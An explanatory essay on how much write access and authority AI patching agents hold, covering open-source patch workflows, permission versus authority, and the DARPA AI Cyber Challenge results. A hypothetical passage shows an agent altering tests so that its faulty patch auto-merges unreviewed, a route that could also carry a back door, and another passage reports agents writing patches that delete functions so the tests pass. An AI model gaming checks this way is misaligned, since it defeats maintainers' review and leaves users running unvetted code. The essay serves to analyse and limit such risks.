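# Write access and authority granted to AI systems that automatically patch software

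## How a software fix travels from a bug report to a running machine

Automated patching systems are programs that search other software for vulnerabilities and write patches for them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner did not allow, and a patch is a change meant to remove it. Programmers have long used automatic tools to search for vulnerabilities, but until recently they wrote most patches by hand. Systems that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do both. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that one such system, Google DeepMind's CodeMender, had supplied 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

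A patch protects a computer only after it has been added to the project's official code, included in a release, and installed on that computer. At nearly every step, a person, a company, or a program following someone's rules can let the change through or hold it back. A system that writes patches might need some of those powers, and its operators might give it more than it needs.

Suppose an open-source library named libfolio decodes scanned documents. A library is code that other programs use so that their authors don't have to write it themselves, and open source means that anyone may read, copy and modify the code. A hospital server receives scanned referral letters from outside clinics, and the server's records software uses libfolio to turn each scan into an image on a doctor's screen.

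Each scan begins with a header that gives the size of the image. libfolio reserves that much memory, then copies in the whole file. If the file is larger than the header states, the copy runs past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow (the heap is the pool of memory that a program draws on while it runs). An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes make the server execute instructions of their choice, and only needs to send a referral letter to deliver them. The fix adds one comparison before the copy to check that the data fits in the reserved space.

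### Why one library is on so many machines

Real libraries of this sort spread very widely. curl, a tool and library for moving data across networks, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its lead maintainer, Stenberg (2026), in *the state of curl*. Nobody has counted them, and the project's documentation describes an earlier figure of twenty billion as a guess based on observations and trends. People have run curl on 111 operating systems and 28 processor architectures. Its code is only about 176,000 lines long. In the twelve months to May 2026, seven people entered changes into it, and two of them made 98 percent of the entries.

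Makers of phones, cars and medical equipment each copy the same library into their products. So do Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble thousands of open-source programs into a complete operating system. Engineers call the original project "upstream" and everyone who takes code from it "downstream". When the upstream code has a flaw, every copy has it too, and the fix has to reach each copy separately.

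In 2014 the security firm TrustedSec attributed a breach at Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain, to Heartbleed, a memory flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. It said the attackers read login details from a network device's memory, used them to log in, and eventually stole about 4.5 million patient records. The chain ran 206 hospitals, according to TIME's *Devastating Heartbleed Flaw Was Used in Hospital Hack*. TrustedSec relied on an anonymous source close to the investigation, so its account of the method is less certain than the theft itself.

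### Report and reproduction

A researcher notices the missing comparison in libfolio and builds a scan that crashes the library. That file is a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it. She sends it privately to the project's maintainers, who have the right to decide which changes enter it.

Maintainers should then follow a fairly standard process, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) sets out in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*. They acknowledge the report within a day or two, then reproduce the problem, here by opening the researcher's file on their own copy. They classify it as intended behaviour, an ordinary bug, a feature request, or a vulnerability. Only vulnerabilities continue through the security process. If the maintainers cannot reproduce the problem and the reporter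 stops answering, they can decline to issue an advisory.

Maintainers can already stop a fix at this stage, and they do. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week studying curl in cooperation with OpenAI, "presumably using their models", according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the maintainers had confirmed one as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's figure for the reports they receive, which is more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

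Once a vulnerability is confirmed, the researcher and the maintainers agree on an embargo, a period in which neither side publishes anything about it. The mailing list that Linux distributions use for advance warnings allows embargoes of at most 14 days, the coordination centre CERT/CC publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, and Google's default is 90 days. A longer embargo gives the maintainers more time to get the patch right, but also gives attackers more time to find the flaw on their own. The maintainers also request a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue and lets downstream users check whether they have the fix.

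### Patch, tests, approval and merge

libfolio's code sits in a repository, a store that holds the files together with a record of every change to them. A repository can contain several parallel versions, or branches, and the official one is usually named "main". A programmer who wants to try something makes a side branch and works there without disturbing the main code. GitHub, the hosting service where libfolio keeps its repository, also lets any stranger make a fork, a personal copy of a public repository, and change that instead. From either place the programmer can open a pull request: a proposed change, held apart from the main code until someone approves and merges it. So proposing a fix to a public project requires no write access to the project's own repository, not even to a side branch.

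A public pull request that fixes a security flaw, for example by adding a missing size check, shows attackers where to look. OpenSSF therefore recommends writing the patch in a private copy and making it public only on release. Fewer people see the patch this way, and OpenSSF acknowledges that it may fail to fix the problem or may break something else. When OpenSSF wrote its guide, GitHub's private copies also could not run a project's automated tests, so maintainers had to run them on their own machines.

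Automated tests are small programs that feed the software known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. curl has 2,295 of them. Many projects run their tests on every proposed change, which is called continuous integration. The libfolio maintainers add a test with the researcher's file, which should now produce an error message instead of a crash. They also rerun the old tests to check that ordinary letters still open.

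Someone then has to approve the patch, and someone has to merge it into the main code. On a small project, one maintainer may do both in a minute. Larger projects can set rules for the main branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can require a set number of approving reviews, approval from the designated owner of the affected files, passing tests, or approval by someone other than the person who made the latest change. Under such rules, contributors with write access can change side branches directly, but their changes reach the main code only through an approved pull request. GitHub can also merge the change automatically once every condition is met, so a program may take the last step under rules that a person chose earlier.

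By default, the rules do not apply to administrators. Any person or program with write access to the repository can also report a required test as passed, even if the rules limit that access to side branches, unless an administrator has specified which app the result must come from.

Bots already contribute under arrangements like these. Stenberg's list of the twenty contributors who wrote the most changes to curl over the year to May 2026 includes two programs, renovate[bot] with 121 changes and dependabot[bot] with 16. Neither is on his list of the seven who entered changes into the repository.

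### Build, signature and release

A build pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs, turns the source code that the maintainers merged into the machine code that the hospital's server runs. It fetches the source, compiles it, often pulls in other libraries, and packs the result into a file that users can install. Anyone who controls the pipeline can change that file without touching the repository. SLSA is a framework for protecting this part of the route. It is meant to address the risk that someone can alter code at each link from source to distribution, so the code that a machine runs may differ from the code that reviewers checked.

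Signatures close part of the gap. A program computes a signature from the finished package and a signing key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the package and that nobody has altered it since. The check cannot show whether the code is any good, and a thief with the key can make malicious code look official. Some projects, such as curl, also publish reproducible releases, which outsiders can rebuild from the source and compare with the official files. Stenberg's list of curl's safeguards also includes two-factor login for everyone who can commit to the repository, and test jobs that can read the repository but not write to it.

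A maintainer with access to the pipeline and the key now releases the new version. If many companies depend on libfolio, the project may have warned some of them in confidence so that they could prepare. OpenSSF puts this notice at between one and thirty working days. The project publishes a description of the flaw along with the new version. Holding back the details would gain little, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see which check was missing. From that day, the hospital's unpatched server is in more danger than before.

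### From the release to the hospital

The hospital gets libfolio from its server's Linux distribution, not directly from the libfolio project. The distribution's maintainers take the fix, build their own package, sign it with their own key and publish it on an update channel, the service from which machines fetch new versions. The records software may also contain a private copy of libfolio, added by its vendor. The distribution's update doesn't change that copy, so the vendor has to repeat the same steps.

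The US standards institute's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) divides the process of deploying an update into setting priorities, scheduling, obtaining the patch, checking that it is authentic, testing it, installing it, restarting whatever needs a restart, and confirming that the change took effect. Different people can delay different steps. An administrator has the rights to install a patch, but the department that uses the server may allow restarts only in a monthly maintenance window. Contracts for some regulated equipment let only the manufacturer apply a patch, after testing and certification. Other products install whatever their vendor sends from the cloud, so the vendor has the power to deploy.

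Organisations sometimes have good reason to delay a patch. It can change security settings as a side effect, opening a new hole while closing the old one, or it can stop the software from working. Either could be serious on a hospital server. Souppaya and Scarfone write that more testing reduces disruptions but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. They also think no organisation can keep up with patching without automation.

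Patching is especially slow in hospitals. Vendors of consumer products often patch in days or weeks, whereas health care technology can take more than a year to patch at scale, according to *UPGRADE*, a programme description from ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The agency blames the number of connected devices, thin technical staffing and the difficulty of taking equipment out of use. Having a machine write the libfolio patch in ten minutes instead of an afternoon would solve none of these problems, so ARPA-H is paying to automate later steps. It has committed up to $43 million to teams that aim to cut the delay from months to days, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. One of the teams, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, intends to automate the development, testing and deployment of fixes.

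### Which steps AI agents perform

Most systems that now write patches are AI agents, which are language models that can call tools and run commands. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it reads that text, executes any command it contains, such as "open this file" or "run the tests", and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. What an agent can do directly therefore depends on which commands the surrounding program will execute, and with whose passwords and keys.

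With a code search tool and a debugger (a program that pauses other software and inspects its memory), an agent can do much of what the libfolio researcher and maintainers did. Popa and Flynn describe a crash report that showed a heap buffer overflow, although the underlying mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements; CodeMender traced the mistake and changed a few lines. OpenAI's Aardvark, since renamed Codex Security, handles similar steps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent reads a repository and each new change, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox (an environment cut off from real systems), and attaches a patch for a person to review before it becomes a pull request. When CodeMender launched in October 2025, human researchers also reviewed every patch before submitting it. The entrants in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government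 competition for systems of this kind, patched software without access to live code.

Agents now do much of the early work of turning a bug report into a running fix, and governments and companies have begun to automate the later steps too. The whole process involves eight separate rights: to read the code, to run code in isolation, to propose a change, to write to a side branch, to approve, to merge, to build and release, and to deploy. In the libfolio case, no single person or organisation needed all eight. Which of these rights does a patching system need, and what follows from holding them?

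## Permission and authority: what a system may do and what it can bring about

A patching agent's permissions alone do not determine what it can change. Suppose the libfolio maintainers allow an agent only to propose changes, but one of them merges every proposal without reading it. The agent has no write access to the main code, yet everything it proposes ends up there.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the actions it may take on the things it can reach directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, whether through those permissions or through other programs it may interact with.

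*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may write to a computer's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes into the file any text that Bob requests. So Bob has authority to write to the file. His authority depends on two permissions (his to send messages to Alice and hers to write to the file) and on Alice's behavior. An administrator who checks which programs may write to the file will find only Alice. If someone reprograms Alice to refuse Bob's requests, Bob loses his authority even though no permission has changed.

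With patching systems, some of the Alices are people, so a system's authority has to include what it can bring about through people who act on its output, as well as through programs. Miller and Shapiro also observe that permissions depend on the level at which someone describes a computer, while authority doesn't. In GitHub's list of accounts, a merge bot may hold the right to change libfolio's main code. At the operating system level, one of GitHub's processes writes to a disk. Neither description includes the agent that wrote the patch, but the agent's text ends up in libfolio under both.

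### Least privilege and separation of duties

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also argued that it makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold the privilege and need to be audited.

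Miller and Shapiro think the principle of least privilege leaves unclear whether "privilege" means permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. If it means permission, the libfolio agent satisfies the principle, because it holds a single permission and its task requires it. But the agent has more authority than the principle would allow, because its task is to suggest fixes and it can rewrite the library.

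The Unix commands `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` both copy a file, but the copying program needs different access in each case. In the first command, the program receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the user's rights to every file the user might name. In the second, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else, although Unix still gives it the user's full rights. A developer who lends a patching agent their own login is using the first method. Copying libfolio's source into a sandbox, and taking out a text file that contains the patch, is closer to the second.

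An agent can have too little authority. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro stress in *The Structure of Authority* that least authority includes enough authority to get the job done, in the right amount and at the right time. An agent needs to run libfolio to check that its patch stops the crash. It may also need a network connection to download the other libraries that libfolio uses, but its operators can cut the connection after the download and before the agent opens a malicious scan from a stranger.

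Another of the eight principles is separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold them. Saltzer and Schroeder write that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to compromise the protected information. Their examples include bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. The three dangers they list match the ways a patching system can do harm. It can make an error, an outsider can manipulate it, or it can pursue goals its operators did not intend. A second key helps against all three, even if nobody knows in advance which to expect.

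*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) takes a related rule, separation of duties, from business practice. The rule is meant to prevent fraud and error in company records by ensuring that no single party can complete a sensitive action alone. When a company buys something, different employees authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice, and authorise payment. An employee who invents an order then can't also confirm the delivery, although employees who collude can still cheat. In the paper's most basic version of the rule, whoever creates or certifies a procedure may not also run it on live data. The equivalent in a software project would be that whoever writes the tests can't use a pass on those tests to get their own code merged.

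### The eight rights

Read access lets an agent see a project's source code and history. This does no harm for libfolio, since anyone may read it, but a company's private code may contain passwords or unfixed flaws, and an agent that can also send messages out can leak them. Permission to run code in isolation lets an agent execute it in a sandbox. As long as the sandbox holds, the worst result is wasted computing time. An agent with both permissions can produce a proof of vulnerability, which is most of what an attack requires, but the agent needs a route out of the sandbox before the attack can hurt anyone.

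Proposing a change means submitting it to whoever decides on it, usually as a pull request. A bad proposal takes up maintainers' time, and a public one can reveal the flaw it fixes. Any further harm depends on what other people and programs do with the proposal. Writing to a side branch changes the project's stored code outside the main version. An agent that can do this can damage a colleague's unfinished work. If the project lets old approvals stand after the code changes, the agent can also add a line to a pull request that reviewers have already approved, and whoever merges it will merge the unreviewed line too.

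Approving a change records a judgment that counts towards the project's conditions for merging, but does not alter any code. A party that can only approve can let through someone else's bad patch, or hold up a good one by withholding approval. If the same party can also propose changes, it may be able to approve its own work, in which case no second party has to agree. Merging makes a proposed change part of the main code. In a project that requires approvals, the right to merge is mostly a right to choose which approved changes go in and when. Without that requirement, a party that can both propose and merge can put any change into the main code.

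Building and releasing means turning the main code into a package, signing it and publishing it. Whoever holds this right can publish a package that doesn't match the reviewed source. Deploying means installing a release on running machines. A party that can deploy but not build can only choose among existing releases, but it can still reinstall the old version of libfolio that has the overflow, or restart a hospital server in the middle of a clinic. A party with both rights can run its own code on every machine it serves, however strict the repository's merge rules are.

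Operators often can't grant these rights one at a time. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* describes five standard roles. Someone with the lowest, Read, can see the code, propose changes from a fork and submit reviews, but those reviews don't count toward any approvals the project requires. The Write role adds the right to change branches, approve, merge, edit and run the project's automated workflows, create releases and publish packages. So an operator who gives an agent the Write role only so that it can keep its work on a side branch has given it six of the eight rights.

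Branch protection removes some of that access. Changing a protected branch directly requires the higher Maintain role, and only an Admin can merge into one without approval. Organisations that use GitHub Enterprise Cloud can also define their own roles.

### Rights that enlarge other rights

Saltzer and Schroeder ask how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, but also whether O'Hara may change the rule about who has access, whether O'Hara may change who can change that rule, and so on. The same problem comes up in several places in a software repository, some of which look like ordinary files.

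Write access to some files lets a system bring about more than it is permitted to do directly. If a project merges whatever passes its tests, a party that can edit the tests can decide what gets merged. Build files contain commands that the build pipeline executes, so a party that can edit them can control a pipeline that may hold a signing key the party has never had. Someone who reviews only the parser code in a libfolio pull request could miss a change to a build file.

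On GitHub, only people with the Admin role can change a branch's protection rules. But people with the Write role can define a file's code owners, whose approval some projects require. If such a project doesn't protect its list of code owners, someone with the Write role may be able to replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one.

Secrets, such as passwords and keys, can grant permissions outside the repository where they are stored. According to GitHub's *Secure use reference*, any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. If one of them is the password to a company's servers, an agent with write access to the repository can deploy software to those servers, even though GitHub's list of roles doesn't include access to servers. Secrets can also keep working after the arrangement under which someone obtained them ends. GitHub warns that a person who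 has the private half of a deploy key (a key that gives access to a single repository) can keep using it after leaving the organisation.

### Agent A and agent B

Two hypothetical agents work in different projects. Agent A may only propose changes, but its project merges a pull request automatically once the tests pass, and A's proposals may include edits to the tests. Agent B may merge changes, but only after two people approve them, and a separate team deploys. B can't approve anything itself, change the approval rule, or alter an approved pull request. Judged by permissions alone, B looks more dangerous because only B may change the main code.

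Suppose A's project is libfolio, and A receives the report about the heap buffer overflow.

1. A adds the missing size check but gets the limit wrong, so libfolio now rejects every letter longer than one page. An old test that opens a three-page letter fails.
2. A changes that test so that it expects an error message, and puts the new test in the same pull request as the patch. It needs no hidden aim to do this. If its instructions were to make the tests pass, it has followed them.
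3. The project runs the tests as they stand in the pull request, so the altered test judges the altered code. Everything passes.
4. The merge program finds that every test has passed and adds the change to the main code. No person has read it.

The same steps would work if A had inserted a back door. A can get almost any change into the main code as long as it also supplies tests that the change passes.

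B can't do this. It can merge the faulty size check into the main code only if a pull request contains it and two people approve that request, and the repository blocks any earlier merge. If the reviewers miss the mistake, the change reaches the main code, but the deployment team still has to install it. Unlike A, B can leave an approved fix unmerged, which could be serious if nobody else may merge. But A has the greater authority over the code because it alone decides what its change contains, while B can only add changes that two people have approved.

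A's project is plausible. *Auto-merge GitHub Pull Requests After GitHub Actions Pass* (2025), a set-up guide, tells readers to require passing checks but treats human approval as optional. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, however, only someone with write permission can turn on automatic merging for a pull request, and it turns off if someone without write permission pushes new changes to the branch. So a maintainer has to turn it on after A has finished, or a bot has to do so on the maintainers' standing instructions. If a bot does this for every pull request, A can get its changes merged without anyone's help.

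B is harder to set up than A. The standard GitHub role that lets B merge changes also lets it approve them, edit workflows and read the repository's secrets. If an operator gives B that role and also keeps the deployment password in the repository, B can deploy as well as merge.

Small changes to these projects would reverse the comparison. If libfolio ran the tests from its main branch and ignored A's edits to them, A could only get in changes that pass the existing tests, though a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong. If B could also propose changes, and its two reviewers approved everything, B could get anything into the main code.

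### A careless reviewer, a copyist and a ranking agent

A required review is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. The careless reviewer may not use that opportunity. On Miller's definition, a reviewer who approves everything is in Alice's position, and the agent has authority to change the main code as long as the reviewer keeps doing so. Most reviewers reject some changes, so the agent's authority covers only the changes they would approve, and identifying those takes evidence about how well people review.

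Some operators give an agent no access to the repository. It prints a patch on the screen, and a developer copies it into the project by hand. This removes the agent's permission to change the repository, but it reduces the agent's authority only if the developer does more than copy, for example by reading the patch, understanding it and typing out their own version. If the developer pastes patches in unread, the agent still determines what enters the project, although copying by hand limits how many changes it can make in a day. Copying also hides where the changes came from, because the project's history records them under the developer's name. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations and the unit of accountability. Here, the accountable principal is a developer who may not have read the code.

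An agent that only ranks bug reports writes no code, but it can still have some authority over the software. GitHub's Triage role suits such an agent because it lets a person or program label, assign and close reports without write access to the code. Before that role existed, according to GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions*, a project could only give someone more than read access by letting them modify its source code.

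Suppose the libfolio maintainers have time for ten reports a week and always take the top ten. If the agent ranks the heap buffer overflow eleventh every week, the hospital's server stays open to attack because of that ranking. The agent therefore has authority over which flaws remain, though it can't add one. How much authority it has again depends on the maintainers. If they read the whole list and use the ranking as a hint, the agent can delay a fix by perhaps a day. Projects that receive more reports than they can read, as curl's figures suggest some soon will, are less able to do this. The Triage role also allows the agent to close the report, and then the maintainers may never look at it.

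### Whether authority is too broad to measure

One objection to the ranking agent example is that authority seems to have no limit if it covers every effect a system can cause through anyone who acts on its output. A developer might learn a habit from one of the agent's patches and repeat it years later in another company's product. A critic could also ask why anyone would replace permissions, which an administrator can look up in a table, with something nobody can measure.

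Miller accepts part of this. He calls a program's exact authority intractable, since it depends on how all the programs along the way will behave. His answer is to calculate something larger that is certain to contain it. If EA stands for the authority that a program will actually have, then

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

where the symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. TA is the bound one gets by looking only at who may interact with whom, on the assumption that every party passes on whatever it can. BA is a tighter bound that also uses knowledge of how some of the parties behave. If an effect is outside either bound, the program can't cause it. If it's inside, the answer is "maybe". Permissions are easier to look up, but Miller classes any analysis that stops at them as unsafe, because it can miss indirect access. In the case of A, it would miss the whole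 problem.

By the looser bound, both agents might be able to change a running server, since each has a path through the main code to a release. Knowing how the software on that path behaves rules out more for B than for A. B's repository blocks any merge without two approvals, which excludes all unapproved code. A's merge program accepts only code that passes the tests, but this excludes very little because A writes the tests.

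In practice, someone can work out such a bound by listing the parties that act on an agent's output, one after another, with the check that each applies. For agent A, if libfolio also releases new versions automatically, the list might look like this:

| Party | What it does with A's change | Check | Can A alter the check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge program | Adds it to the main code | All tests pass | Yes, in the same pull request |
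| Release pipeline | Builds, signs and publishes it | The build finishes without errors | Yes, by editing the build files |
| Linux distribution's maintainers | Repackage it | Their own tests, perhaps a look at the changes | No |
| Hospital administrator | Installs it | A trial on a spare server, if there is one | No |

So A can put code of its choice into an official, signed libfolio release. That code reaches the hospital only if it passes two checks that A doesn't control. If nobody knows how good those checks are, the cautious assumption is that they let everything through. The table doesn't include the habit that a developer picks up from a patch, and it doesn't need to if the question is what A can do to the hospital's server through libfolio.

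Miller points out that an overly large bound on authority leads people to reject arrangements that would have been fine. An operator who assumes that every reviewer approves everything will see no difference between a project with two careful reviewers and a project with none. To get a tighter bound, the operator has to rely on somebody's behaviour. A merge program is easier to rely on than a hurried maintainer because the operator can read its code. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds using a small model programming language, but a human reviewer is not a program in that language.

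Miller's bounds describe models of systems in which every program keeps to the rules of its platform. They deliberately ignore hidden channels and faults in the platform itself. This simplification is reasonable for most programs, but less so for a patching agent, because its job is to find places where software fails to enforce its own rules, and the sandbox, the merge program and the release pipeline are all software that could fail in this way.

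## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: patching without access to live code

The AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, is the largest test so far of how well programs can patch software when they have almost no access to it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025 as a successor to DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

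*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the final from the code of all seven systems and the organisers' database of results. Members of three teams, including the winner, wrote the study with staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition. They therefore knew the systems well but were describing their own work.

The final ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had made 53 challenge projects from copies of real open-source software, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They scored 48 of these, in which they had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The systems also earned points for finding flaws that were already in the original software.

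### What the systems received and returned

A scored challenge consisted of source code, tools for building and running it, a deadline, and one or more harnesses. A harness is a small program that feeds data into one part of a larger program. If libfolio had been a challenge project, its harness might have passed a file directly to the image decoder, so that a system could test malformed scans without installing the hospital's records software.

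In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems also received a diff, a text file that lists the lines a change adds and removes, and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. In the other 16, they had to search the whole project. The organisers also sent 13 warnings like those code-scanning tools produce, five of them false, and asked the systems to judge which were right.

A system could return proofs of vulnerability, patches, verdicts on the warnings, and "bundles" that grouped these by flaw. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline.

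During a round, the only communication was between the team's system and a single web service, according to lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug. To submit a patch, the system sent only the text of the diff, encoded as data, and received an identification number, according to the documentation AIxCC published for the service. The system could later check whether the patch had passed.

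Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), a summary by a firm that later finished second, says that systems could receive no human assistance while finding or patching vulnerabilities. DARPA enforced this rule by revoking each team's access to its own cloud account when the round opened, according to its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The systems could reach the competition service, approved language models, and whatever they needed to build and run the harnesses, but not the rest of the internet. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, describes this isolation as a way to keep the competition fair, and it also left the systems with about as little access as a patching program can have.

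Some teams scored much lower because no one was on call when their systems failed. The main scheduling machine of one system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how its system submitted its work. Zhang and colleagues think that differences in stability explain most of the gap between the teams' scores. In ordinary use, an operator could restart a failed system without giving it any more access.

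### How the organisers checked a patch

The competition service applied each patch to a fresh copy of the challenge, rebuilt the software and ran its functional tests, which check that the software still works normally. A patch that failed only these tests didn't lower the team's accuracy rating. DARPA reasoned that programmers normally revise a pull request after a failed test, and that some systems couldn't run the tests themselves.

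After the deadline, the organisers tested each patch against every proof of vulnerability that they or any team had produced for the same flaw, and the patch had to stop all of the crashes. A libfolio patch that only rejected one particular malicious scan would have failed if a rival team had crashed the decoder with a different one. People then reviewed the patches by hand and turned down some that had passed every automatic check.

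The rules also barred the method agent A used to get its faulty size check into libfolio. A patch could change only C or Java source code, depending on the project, and could not pass by altering the harness or the functional tests. A patch that broke these rules scored nothing and counted against the team's accuracy.

Wrong answers were fairly cheap, however. DARPA multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

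1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions on that challenge that were accurate. At r = 0.5 the multiplier is about 0.94, so a system that was wrong half the time lost only 6 percent of its points. The team Theori came third even though just 31.7 percent of its counted patches were correct. (The penalty did cost it second place.) Most of its bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. A scoring service can process such a burst at little cost, but maintainers would have to read it.

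### Which of the eight rights the systems held

DARPA's guide doesn't describe access in terms of the eight rights, but its rules on submissions and networking imply the following.

| Right | Position in the final |
| --- | --- |
| Read | Yes, for the organisers' copies of the code |
| Run code in isolation | Yes, on cloud machines with restricted internet access |
| Propose | Only to the scoring service, never to a project's maintainers |
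| Write to a side branch | No; the systems edited their own working copies |
| Approve | No |
| Merge | No |
| Build and release | They could build the software to test it, but could not release it |
| Deploy | No |

During the final, no system had any rights over a real project, not even the right to open a pull request, which any stranger has. Five of the challenges used copies of curl, and its lead maintainer recounts in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that he had to look up afterwards how the organisers had planted flaws in them.

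The systems did control the machines they ran on. Atlantis, the winner, could add and remove cloud servers while it worked, and spent about $74,000 on them. A mistake in managing them could have wasted a lot of money, but it couldn't have changed anybody's software.

Such limited access may have been enough only because the organisers had done much of the preparation. They chose the projects, got them to build, and supplied the harnesses. They did not score the five challenges that came without harnesses. DARPA also counted a flaw as a vulnerability only if an input could trigger a crash through a harness. Suppose the hospital's records software lets a clerk open files from a department where she doesn't work. Nothing crashes, and a system might need a test installation with realistic user accounts to detect the problem.

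The objection is correct that a patching system may need more than source code and a harness. But a test installation can also run in a sandbox, so the system would need more to read and run, but it still would not need permission to merge. The competition supports the general claim that a program can write and test a patch without being able to merge it into the project.

### How Atlantis wrote a patch

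Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung Research, built Atlantis. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, describe the part that wrote the patches. A coordinator program hands out work to several worker programs, and each worker runs a series of AI agents. If Atlantis had received libfolio, and its bug-finding part had produced a scan that crashed the decoder, the patching part would have proceeded roughly like this:

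1. The coordinator opens the scan in versions of libfolio that contain the patches it has already written. If one of them stops the crash, the coordinator assumes that the flaw is the same and drops the scan.
2. Otherwise it sends the crash to a free worker.
3. The worker starts the first agent on a fixed list. The agent studies the crash log, looks up the functions involved and writes a diff. If it can't produce a patch, the worker starts the next agent.
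4. The worker applies the diff to its own copy of libfolio, compiles the result, opens the malicious scan again and runs the tests.
5. If everything passes, the coordinator checks whether the new patch also stops other crashes that are still waiting, and removes those from the queue. It also checks whether the new patch covers everything that an earlier patch fixed. If so, it merges the two.
6. The coordinator submits the patch to the competition service.

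The team fixed the order of the agents because, during development, some agents quickly produced patches that deleted the faulty function or made it return before doing any work. Deleting libfolio's decoder would prevent the overflow, and the patch might pass every test if the project had few. Atlantis took the first acceptable patch to arrive, so without a fixed order, patches from fast, careless agents would often have been chosen. The team therefore started the list with the agents more likely to write correct patches.

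Steps 1 and 5 save work, but Kim, Min and colleagues warn that merging can produce one complicated patch for several separate problems. Such a patch would be harder for a maintainer to review than several small ones.

This process never touches the project's repository. The agents read the code and the workers build and run it on the patching system's own machines, and the result is a text file. Atlantis patched 31 of 43 vulnerabilities this way, more than any other system. The 43 appears to be the number that Atlantis itself had found, since the team's own report gives the same figure. One of its patches fixed a real flaw in pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files. After the competition, the team discovered that the maintainers had adopted an identical patch, though this is only one case of a system without access to a project producing the same fix as its maintainers.

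### The results

The counts come from DARPA's August 2025 announcement of the results, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, and from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Andrew Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, showed on stage. The counts cover all seven teams together, so a flaw counts as patched if at least one system patched it.

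| | Found | Patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted vulnerabilities (63) | 54 | 43 |
| Real vulnerabilities in Java | 12 | 11 |
| Real vulnerabilities in C | 6 | 0 |

The published percentages are less reliable than the counts. Carney reported in his slides that the teams found 77 percent of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 61 percent, based on a total of 70. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the figures to 86 and 68 percent. DARPA's announcement described the 68 percent as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified", but it is the share of all those planted (43 of 63). The teams patched about 80 percent of the 54 they identified.

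Zhang and colleagues, who worked later from the organisers' full records, count 25 real vulnerabilities and 12 patches, while DARPA counts 18 and 11. By both counts, the systems found real flaws that they failed to patch. They patched none of the six real flaws in C, but this is weak evidence that they were worse at patching C, because the sample is very small and the maintainers of one affected project had already found and fixed theirs in parallel. The systems also patched many planted flaws in C, and DARPA reports similar success rates for the two languages.

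Three of the 11 patches for real flaws had no proof of vulnerability. Some systems would submit a patch for code that looked wrong, even if they had never made it fail. A maintainer who receives such a patch can't begin by reproducing the problem.

DARPA also reports an average cost of about $152 per task. According to Carney's slides, a "task" is any successful submission, such as a patch or a correct verdict on a warning, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. This overstates what a single system would cost, because all the teams worked on the same challenges.

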